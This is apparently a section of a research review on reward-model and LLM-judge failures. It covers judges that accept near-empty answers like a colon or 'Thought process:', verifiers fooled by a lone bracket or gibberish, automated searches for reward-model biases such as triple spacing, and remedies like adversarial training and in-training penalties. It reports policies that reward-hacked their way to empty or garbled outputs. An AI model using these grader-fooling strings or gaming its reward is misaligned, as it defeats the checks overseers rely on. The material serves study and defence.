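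The original reWordBench was not public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it with advice from its creators. Crome outperformed the methods they compared it with on 21 of 23 transformations in their main setting. Its accuracy was still about a fifth lower on the transformed benchmark than on the ordinary one, only slightly better than the 21.5% drop for another method that also adds artificial training pairs. Across three base models and two kinds of reward model, Crome's accuracy on ordinary conversation was 0.3 to 1.5 points lower than with standard training, but its accuracy in every other category was higher.

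### Judges that accept an empty answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered that an LLM judge can be fooled even when it receives the correct answer along with the response. They found this when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, read each question, the smaller model's response and a reference answer, then replied yes (a reward of 1) or no (0). During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

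The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:", and in another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct, even though an opener alone does not answer the question.

The KL penalty could do little to stop this. Its coefficient was 0.01, so a bare opener that had become a million times as likely as it was under the reference policy would have incurred a penalty of only 0.14 points, compared with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer. The researchers also normalised the rewards, which changes their scale but not the direction of the incentive.

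To see how widespread the problem was, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten near-empty responses. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each as the answer to every question in five test sets. None of them answers a question, so every yes from a reward model is a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate over the ten responses, then the highest rate for any one response on any test set.

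| Judge | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (harder school mathematics) | AIME (competition problems) | Natural-Reasoning (open questions) | Multi-subject | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 76.6% | 66.2% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 55.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 62.3% | 51.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 9.0% | 31.0% |
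| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 20.2% | 10.4% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 87.0% |

Results varied widely around the averages. General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of the competition problems but never accepted a full stop on them. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH questions and on none of the multi-subject ones. A check with one symbol on one test set could easily have missed the fault in either judge.

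The list of ten is also far from complete. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for others close in meaning to the openers they already had. One of these, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the arithmetic questions.

### Larger judges and longer deliberation

Larger judges were often worse. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the near-empty responses, while Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 12.6%. The larger Llama model accepted 80.6% and the smaller one 76.9%. In the Qwen family, false positives were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. However, the smallest model's verdicts on real answers were nearly useless, agreeing with GPT-4o's at a kappa of 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

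Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves. They may then see that their own solution matches the reference answer and reply yes without properly checking the response. If so, hiding the question should reduce false positives. With the question hidden, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on the school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On the open questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Hiding the question is also a poor remedy for open questions, because a judge may need the question to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

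Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate on the multi-subject questions fell from 51.4% to 5.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate on the school arithmetic questions rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Polling different judges may also help less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the errors of nine frontier judges were so correlated that their votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

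### Truncated answers as negative examples

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix this by training a judge to reject solution openings that have no substance. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these sentences as wrong. A typical one says only that the solver needs to find two sets and their intersection. The researchers then added these examples to 160,000 existing judgements and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. None of the ten test responses was in the training data. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% and a maximum of 2.9%.

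Most of the improvement came from the 160,000 judgements rather than the truncated answers. Other researchers had already fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the judgements alone, which cut its average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the truncated answers mainly reduced the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

The added training examples did little harm to the judge's ordinary accuracy. On VerifyBench, a test of judges with human-checked labels, Master-RM-7B scored 94.5%, compared with 95.0% for the judge trained without those examples. On the harder version, it scored 84.4%, compared with 82.5%. Its agreement with human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91. The test responses were similar to the training examples, since both were openings with no answer, so these results are weak evidence of how Master-RM-7B would handle a complete wrong answer with a persuasive phrase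 attached.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that false-positive rates exceeded 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset when attackers searched the judge's own output distribution for tokens that would fool it. Those rates are an upper bound. Realistic tokens appended to a response produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama, and at most 23% on those based on Qwen or Gemma. These newer figures are for open models, so they can't show whether the successors to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet still accept a colon.

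### Verifiers that accept a single bracket

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) saw a policy discover such weaknesses by itself. They first studied rule-based verifiers for mathematics, which almost never accept a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average, often because an answer was in an unexpected form, such as 45° instead of π/4. They therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, the trained policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%.

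They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 updates, the reward from this verifier rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. Its accuracy peaked at only 55.6% and eventually collapsed. The same thing happened on a second mathematics dataset and on a collection of general science questions.

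GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, because it often accepted near-empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. But that flaw would tend to hide this kind of reward hacking, which makes the fall in its assessment more convincing.

Huang and colleagues then wrote 13 kinds of deceptive answer and tried them on 471 problems. The table shows how often some of the verifiers accepted three of these kinds.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | HTML or Markdown |
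|---|---|---|---|
| Small verifier before fine-tuning | 23.6% | 20.8% | 13.6% |
| Small verifier after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 5.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

These rates did not predict what happened in training. Fine-tuning halved the small verifier's acceptance of gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used to exploit it. Before fine-tuning, the verifier accepted both tricks more than a fifth of the time, but the policy never exploited that version. Huang and colleagues suspect their policy was too weak to find the vulnerability. Chance in sampling may also have contributed.

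Qwen2.5-72B looks almost immune in this table but was among the worst judges in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for general-purpose models left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. Their fine-tuned verifier received the question, so the prompt may also partly explain why it did worse.

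The most robust verifier was xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. They repeated the training run with xVerify-3B, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Skipping the reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' main test told the general-purpose judges to reply with only yes or no, and many of them failed badly. The judges that were robust in both studies gave direct verdicts and had been fine-tuned on verification. However, xVerify-3B was less accurate on ordinary answers. It recognised 78% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, compared with 86% for General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning.

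### Removing a bias from inside the model

Skywork has since replaced the reward models that Wu and colleagues tested. In 2026, Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including three from Skywork's second generation. One of those three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They found that other hand-written changes still moved the scores. They did not repeat the tests with spaces or leftover code, so it's unclear whether the new generation handles those better.

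One of these was to put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Doing this to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy in picking it over wrong answers by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected the results, with differences of 2% to 28% across positions.

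Trying to remove a reward model's bias towards long answers can leave it biased towards short ones. The researchers compared correct and incorrect solutions to arithmetic problems, some about 170 words long and others padded to almost 480. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, favoured the padded solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data, favoured the short ones and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

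Fein and colleagues' own repair, mechanistic reward shaping, needs no retraining. It works on h, the list of numbers from which a scalar model's output layer computes the score. The researchers collect h for many responses with a feature and many without it, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents the feature. They then remove from h whatever lies along that direction:

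h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the output layer is linear, so that r = w · h + b, the corrected score is:

r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The correction is large when a response has a lot of the feature and the output layer gives that direction a lot of weight. If the output layer gives the direction no weight, w · p is zero and the score doesn't change. The risk is that the correction also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction as the bias.

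The method reduced the biases toward length and certainty. It also reduced the bias toward particular answer positions in three of the models. Removing the length or position direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing the uncertainty direction did not change it. The researchers' statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, which is a lenient standard. In best-of-n sampling on arithmetic problems, with 64 responses to each problem, removing the length direction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

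This treatment did not work well for agreement with the user. On questions that the models otherwise got right, they sided with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to side with users who were right, apparently because the models' representations of agreement and correctness overlap.

Fein and colleagues did not try the method on formatting errors. Triple spacing looks like a good candidate, since it is a simple feature and matched pairs are easy to make. An unclosed code block may be harder, because the researchers read h at the last token, and the method can work only if h still contains some information about a line missing much earlier.

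## Searches for faults nobody thought to test

Hand-written tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. Wang and colleagues built an automatic search that generates its own candidate faults, and used it to discover that a leading reward model often favours triple-spaced text. The search needs only the reward model's scores, so it works on any reward model a tester can query.

### How the search works

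The researchers wrote 20 topics by hand, such as Python debugging questions and requests for a how-to guide. For each topic, one language model thought up situations and another wrote several prompts for each situation. They searched topic by topic because a reward model may favour a feature in one kind of request and not in another. Real users' prompts may differ from these synthetic ones. The search for one topic goes as follows:

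1. Six open language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, write responses to the prompts, and the reward model scores them.
2. Another language model reads several responses to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the differences. The researchers reverse the scores beforehand, so this model sees the highest-scoring responses as the worst ones and looks for flaws in them. They don't tell it that the scores come from a reward model under test, because it might then recite biases it already knows about.
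3. A language model merges near-duplicates, which leaves about 64 candidate features.
4. GPT-5-mini adds each feature to existing responses and changes as little else as possible. The rewritten response and the original form a matched pair.
5. The reward model scores both versions, which gives the feature's bias strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, chooses the better version. The feature's win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the version that has it.
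6. The search keeps about 16 candidates that combine a high bias strength with a low win rate. A language model writes four variations of each, and the search returns to step 3.

The search considers about 320 candidates over five rounds and keeps 10. In each round it drops up to 40% of the candidates for low bias strength and up to 30% for a high win rate. A candidate with a negative bias strength can therefore survive if enough others do worse.

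Testing many features produces false alarms. If 10 features have no effect and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, at least one will pass 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the finalists again on new prompts. They then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect) by the number of finalists. In the example above, this lowers the chance of any false alarm from 40% to 5% or less.

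In this round, the researchers also used GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, three rewriters from different companies. A rewriter that adds one feature may accidentally change something else, but three models are less likely to all make the same accidental change. The researchers then removed duplicates and features that people would not mind, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

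The researchers then tested the 17 candidates more strictly, on prompts the search had not used. For each candidate, they took the second-smallest of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it and multiplied it by 17. The result had to be below 0.01, which required p-values below about 0.0003 for at least two rewriters. The reward model's preference and the judge's opposition each had to pass this test.

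### Ten preferences of a leading reward model

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Ten of the 17 candidates passed. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three rewriters.

| Topic of the prompts | Feature added to the response | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
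| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official or agency, without a citation | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| The assistant's consciousness | Short clarifications in parentheses | 1.47 to 2.16 | 26% to 39% |
| The assistant's consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Political opinions | An opening that promises objective analysis | 1.16 to 1.33 | 36% to 41% |
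| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9% to 36% |
| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17% to 26% |
| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | −0.17 to 2.08 | 11% to 55% |
| Unethical requests | A checklist for reporting the behaviour | 0.58 to 2.07 | 12% to 33% |
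| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 21% to 57% |

Triple spacing is the only formatting error in the list. Most of the others are added sentences that range from unnecessary to harmful. In one pair, a user asks whether an update to a video game secretly let players on different systems play together. The original response says it can't verify this. The rewritten one adds that the game's developer stated "No crossplay changes", a quotation the rewriter made up. In another pair, the original response only refuses to help someone sneak into a concert, while the rewritten one also lists the behaviour that usually gives people away. The advice to see a professional is less clearly a fault, since some readers would welcome it.

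Two of the ten features, the encouragement to gather evidence and the list of common mistakes, have weaker support than the others. For each, only one rewriter's pairs showed both a clear preference by the reward model and opposition from the judge. Both features passed because the test counted rewriters separately for the reward model and for the judge, and the two rewriters whose pairs showed the preference were not the same two whose pairs showed the opposition.

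Length may also explain some of the measured preference. The researchers told the rewriters to keep responses about the same length, but several of the published originals are one-line refusals such as "I can't help with that." Any added sentence makes such a reply much longer, and the longer reply may score higher whatever the added sentence contains.

The candidates that failed show why the search needs both the judge and several rewriters. The reward model gave about 0.9 points more to Python answers that ended with "Hope this helps!", but the judge chose each version half the time, so this is a harmless preference by the paper's definition. On requests for TikTok ideas, the preference for long paragraphs over short, punchy lines had a bias strength of 6.37 with one rewriter but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others. A tester with only that rewriter would have reported it as the strongest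 preference of all.

A feature that the search finds may be a narrow case of something broader. The made-up quotations led the researchers to write a more general feature by hand, covering specific invented details that are not obviously wrong. On questions about events that never happened, adding such details had a bias strength of 2.52, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for the version with them. The judge chose that version only 15.6% of the time. The researchers speculate that scores like these may be one reason language models become more convincing during RLHF without becoming more accurate.

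### A check against known preferences

Before the search, Wang and colleagues checked their measurements on seven familiar style features. On 512 varied prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text, by 0.39 points, and penalised emojis by 2.20 points and exclamation marks by 1.02. On 64 requests for how-to guides, the preference for bold text rose to 1.04 and the preference for lists rose from near zero to 2.30. These results roughly match earlier ones in *From Lists to Emojis*, where a different reward model also strongly favoured bold text and disfavoured emojis and exclamation marks.

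The researchers also tested the rewrites. For 16 of the 17 candidates, at least 92% of the rewritten responses had the feature. A language model that saw random pairs without being told the feature named essentially the right feature in 93% of cases. However, language models did all this checking, and GPT-5-mini graded rewrites it had partly written.

The pairs have another weakness. To save money, the researchers compared each rewritten response with an untouched original, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues put both versions through a rewriter. The bias strength therefore includes any effect of rewriting itself. That effect is unlikely to explain the result for triple spaces, because the three rewriters produced almost the same distribution of score differences for that feature.

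### From a typo to triple spaces

No response in the original samples for political opinions had triple spaces. The search reached them because a typo in a single response led a language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. The table shows the successive variations that led from spelling errors to triple spaces.

| Step | Feature | Bias strength | Judge's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
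| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalised spelling errors and repeated words. A search that discarded every feature with a negative bias strength would have stopped at the first row. These early figures come from small batches of prompts, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 means little. On the final test prompts, triple spaces averaged about 1.2.

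The researchers then measured the same feature on all 20 topics, with 240 comparisons for each. Some of the results are below.

| Topic | Bias strength of triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 2.37 |
| The assistant's consciousness | 2.31 |
| Political opinions | 1.39 |
| Medical advice | 1.09 |
| How-to guides | 0.25 |
| Emotional support | 0.20 |
| High-school mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
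| Explanations of scientific concepts | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The reward model clearly favoured triple spaces on 11 topics and penalised them on 7. On the other two, how-to guides and emotional support, the bias was too close to zero to tell its direction. The average bias strength over all 20 topics is about 0.07, so a test that mixed the topics equally would have shown almost no bias, even though the reward model's preference on conspiracy theories corresponds to a predicted 91% in favour of the badly spaced version.

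Nobody has explained this pattern. Wang and colleagues observe that the preference is most common in conversational requests for plain text. A penalty for extra spaces makes sense in code, where spacing can change what a program does, but the penalty was largest for workplace emails, which are also plain text. The reward model may have learned to penalise careless layout only where its training pairs included polished documents, but no one has tested this.

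### What the search can miss

To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted known preferences in two copies of one reward model's scores. In one copy, they added a fixed bonus to every response with a chosen feature. In the other, which served as the judge's scores, they subtracted the same amount from those responses. They added random noise to both copies to represent everything else that affects a score. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists.

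The language model that proposes candidates often identified the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Its success depended more on how common the feature was in the sampled responses. It succeeded most often when many responses had the feature and many did not, and less often when almost all or almost none did. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain.

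The proposing model is given only the sampled responses and their scores, so it can compare responses with and without a feature only if the sample includes both. In a sample of eight responses to a prompt, the chance of this is 99% if half of all responses have the feature, 8% if 1% have it, and 0.8% if 0.1% have it. Most formatting errors are rare in the output of a good language model, so they fall in the range where this step works worst.

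Success at very low bonuses also suggests that the language model was partly guessing. Openings, headings and lists are among the first things a language model would suggest when asked what affects a score, whatever the scores are. The test may therefore overstate how well the search finds unfamiliar faults. The researchers conclude that the search has probably not missed any obvious and widespread preference, but has probably not found everything.

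Writing variations lets the search reach features that no sample contains. The researchers compared five rounds with four variations per candidate, three rounds with eight, and a single round of 320 candidates. Five rounds gave the best results and a single round the worst, though they ran each version only once. Even the best version depends on luck at the start, because the search might never have tried triple spaces if that one typo had not appeared among the samples.

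### Related searches

*BiasScope* (2026) uses a similar loop to look for unknown biases in LLM judges. It starts with answers altered using known biases. A teacher model then checks a judge's verdicts on those answers for signs of other biases. A new bias joins the collection for the next round only if it changes the judge's verdicts on separate data.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose explanations for a particular reward model's choices. Given two responses, it lists features that only the higher-scoring one has. Another model then adds a proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation succeeds only if the first change raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers paired successful explanations with unsuccessful ones as preference data for DPO.

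For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 36% of the time, compared with 48% for a model with only 4 billion parameters that was trained for the task. Even the trained model's explanations failed more than half the time, so a plausible account of why a reward model chose something may well be wrong.

He and colleagues then collected explanations for 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and grouped them into six suspicious patterns, including padding and broadening the answer to neighbouring topics the user had not asked about. They added such patterns to rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward model on the new pairs. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary pairs raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from having more data. The same was true in the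 test's off-topic category, the closest to irrelevant content, where the score rose from 47.4 to 69.5 with ordinary pairs and to 74.3 with the targeted ones.

### Letting the score guide the writing

The searches above start from a description of a feature and then measure its effect. Other researchers skip the description and use the reward model's score to steer a language model toward responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

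REFORM, the method in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), starts with a preference pair and looks for a new version of either response that reverses the order of the scores. The new version counts as a failure if it is still good but scores below the rejected response, or if it is still bad but scores above the preferred one.

To find an underrated good response, they use a policy trained to write good responses. At each step they take the policy's five most likely next tokens and choose the token v that minimises:

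r(x, y + v) − α · log π(v | x, y)

Here y is the response so far, and α sets the weight of fluency relative to a low score. Choosing likely tokens is meant to keep the response good while the search lowers its reward model score. To find overrated bad responses, the search instead uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and raises the score. Scores for partial responses are only a rough guide, because reward models learn from complete responses.

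One response found this way refuses to help with a cyberattack but is full of misspellings and random capitals. The reward model gave it −1.2, while a well-written reply that did help scored 2.1. The harmful reply ranked higher because the reward model penalised the writing errors too heavily, which is the opposite of rewarding them, or because it detected the refusal poorly.

When the researchers let the method choose from ten or more tokens, it found more overrated bad responses, but the text became harder to read, so they stayed with five. They also compared the method with random changes and with asking a large language model to alter known attributes. These simpler methods also found overrated bad responses, but mostly failed to find underrated good ones.

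To repair the reward model, Pathmanathan and Huang added the failures from 5% of the training pairs to the data and trained a new model from scratch. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, a later version of the work, covers two base models and reports that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average. The tests padded responses, or capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second. Training from scratch mattered because fine-tuning the existing reward model on the failures alone cut its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to chance.

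Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them. Someone still has to read the examples and work out what they have in common, whereas Wang and colleagues' search identifies common features from the start.

### Training a policy to find the errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, go further and train a policy whose only purpose is to find responses that a reward model overrates. They had no cheap way to recognise a bad response, so they used a second reward model. With r₁ as the score from the target and r₂ as the score from the other model, the policy's reward is:

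r₁(x, y) − λ · r₂(x, y), if r₁(x, y) > T(x)

T(x) is the average score the target gives to ordinary responses to that prompt, and λ is usually greater than 1. A response that scores below T(x) always gets a lower reward than one that scores above it. The policy therefore learns to write text that the target scores above average and the other reward model scores very low.

Disagreement between reward models is useful for finding bad outliers, but it is almost no help in judging the quality of ordinary responses. In a preliminary test with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the policy's extreme responses and −0.05 for ordinary ones. Searching for disagreement also misses any fault that both reward models favour.

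The researchers attacked three reward models then near the top of RewardBench. The table shows an example of what each model overrated, and how often people and two LLM judges agreed that the attacking response was worse than an ordinary response with a lower score.

| Reward model | Text it overrated | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Repetition of the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
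| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long response | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The search found these formatting errors and pieces of irrelevant content without anyone suggesting them. The faults differ between reward models. Attacks on the Skywork model worked only weakly on the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. A list of faults from one reward model is therefore a poor substitute for searching another.

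The 24% in the table is a problem for any search that relies on an LLM judge. People recognized that most of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B were bad, but Llama 3 405B usually did not. The judge had to prefer the ordinary response whichever response came first, which lowers its rate somewhat, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 71% under the same rule. If Wang and colleagues' judge missed similar faults, their search would discard them as harmless.

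Bukharin and colleagues also used the attacks for training. They paired each one with an ordinary response, marked the ordinary response as preferred and added about 1,000 such pairs to the data, with no new human labels. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began. The main benefit was more stable training, since the best policy was only slightly better than before.

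Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to the attacks being too similar to one another. For the same reason, the failure of the attacks after two rounds shows only that this method can't find more errors, and a different search might. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, about three times the 224 needed for ordinary RLHF.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

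Optimisation can push scores much further when the text doesn't have to make sense. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested the same Skywork model in which Wang and colleagues found the preference for triple spaces. Reference answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.5 points. Two sets of optimised gibberish averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and all 800 responses in the higher-scoring set scored higher than the reference answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the model gives very high scores only to particular kinds of nonsense. A reward model can have this fault even if it leads a benchmark.

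A lead of 26 points may matter less in training than the one or two points for triple spaces. The 1.39 points for triple spaces on political questions are enough to raise a fault's frequency from one in a million responses to about half, according to the formula for the optimal policy with β at 0.1.

The same formula multiplies the odds of the gibberish by about 10^114. But if a gibberish response is 2,000 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole response has a probability of 10^−8000 and would still almost never appear. With a β of 0.001, the factor would be about 10^11,400, and the penalty would no longer rule the gibberish out. The main obstacle would then be that training reinforces only what the policy writes. A policy drifting from good answers toward nonsense would probably score worse before it reached the gibberish, since random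 tokens score so badly.

Pathmanathan and Huang similarly argue that a reward model won't lead a policy toward malformed text like their examples if the starting policy doesn't write such text. This isn't a safe general rule, since the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment did drift into gibberish.

Ordinary training usually produces more normal text than training a policy to attack the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues trained one policy for three times as long as was useful, without instructing it to attack the reward model. In their test with a gold reward model, its responses were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. On the three public reward models, people judged only 18% to 24% of the responses from such policies to be failures, compared with 79% to 100% for the policy trained to attack. Wang and colleagues' search is designed to find small habits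 in otherwise normal responses, so its results are the better guide to what a policy might pick up. However, even triple spaces were absent from the responses they sampled on political questions.

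## Training runs: which faults the policy learns

Several research groups have trained policies and then read their outputs or counted patterns in them. A pattern that becomes more common during training may only accompany something else that scores well. Attributing the pattern to the reward model requires a further test, such as scoring matched pairs of responses or training the same policy against a different reward.

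### Replies that open with "Okay"

Baldo and colleagues published the most detailed record of such habits. They trained policies on two tasks that no program can grade. In one, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and a private scalar reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. In the other, the policy wrote a short story, and a public reward model trained on human preferences between stories scored it. Both policies started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released chat model. Training lasted 200 steps, with 16 responses to each of 32 prompts per step.

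The researchers tested saved versions of each policy on outside benchmarks to measure quality separately from the reward. MindEval has one language model play 50 patients and another grade the counselling from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing has a language model grade stories out of 100. The table compares training on the reward model alone with training that also used the penalties explained in the next part. The last two columns are averages over steps 150 to 200, the end of training.

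| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at the end | Reward model's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. Two other language models graded the same counselling conversations, and their scores showed the same decline. About half of the decline came from one MindEval criterion, which covers natural wording and repeated phrases. The score on that criterion fell by 0.77 points from the best version of the policy to the end of training, while none of the other four fell by more than 0.25.

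The repetition shows in the policies' responses to new prompts. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and the replies grew longer. By the end of the other run, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. When one patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the counselling policy opened with "Okay", recounted the patient's week and offered a bulleted list of exercises. The policy trained with penalties asked the patient what had happened.

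The policy also picks up habits in the reasoning it writes before its response. In the story run, the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The reward model doesn't score the reasoning, so it can't have rewarded this habit directly. Baldo and colleagues point out that a response depends on the reasoning before it, so patterns rewarded in the response may carry over to the reasoning.

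Most of these habits are matters of style, but a few faults in the stories are closer to formatting errors and irrelevant content. During the run with penalties, a language model used to find flaws in high-scoring stories reported garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in the middle of an English sentence, and later reported system logs and ledger pages inserted into the narrative. The researchers did not score the same stories with and without these faults, so a long story with one garbled phrase may have scored well because of everything else in it.

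### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues call their remedy Dynalize. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for flaws that the higher-scoring ones share. It can add one penalty to a list, provided it finds the flaw in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the whole list, and the reward becomes:

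r_t(x, y) = r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalties that y triggers)

A penalty leaves the list once no sampled response triggers it, so the list reflects the policy's current behavior. The reward model still supplies the main signal of quality. The search for new penalties runs in the background, but checking every response takes extra computing power. The method also can't act on a flaw until the policy starts to produce it.

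For example, the "Okay" opening spread with Dynalize just as it had without penalties, until a penalty that explicitly covered it took effect. By the end of training on the reward model alone, more than 90% of counselling replies had at least one of the 20 habits that Dynalize had listed, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. The same judge applied the penalties and counted the habits, so some improvement was to be expected. The benchmark scores are better evidence, and both the peak and final scores were higher with penalties.

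The researchers also tried two remedies that didn't use penalties. In one, they trained the policy on longer conversations, in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model's input then included earlier replies, so it might have given repeated openings lower scores. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

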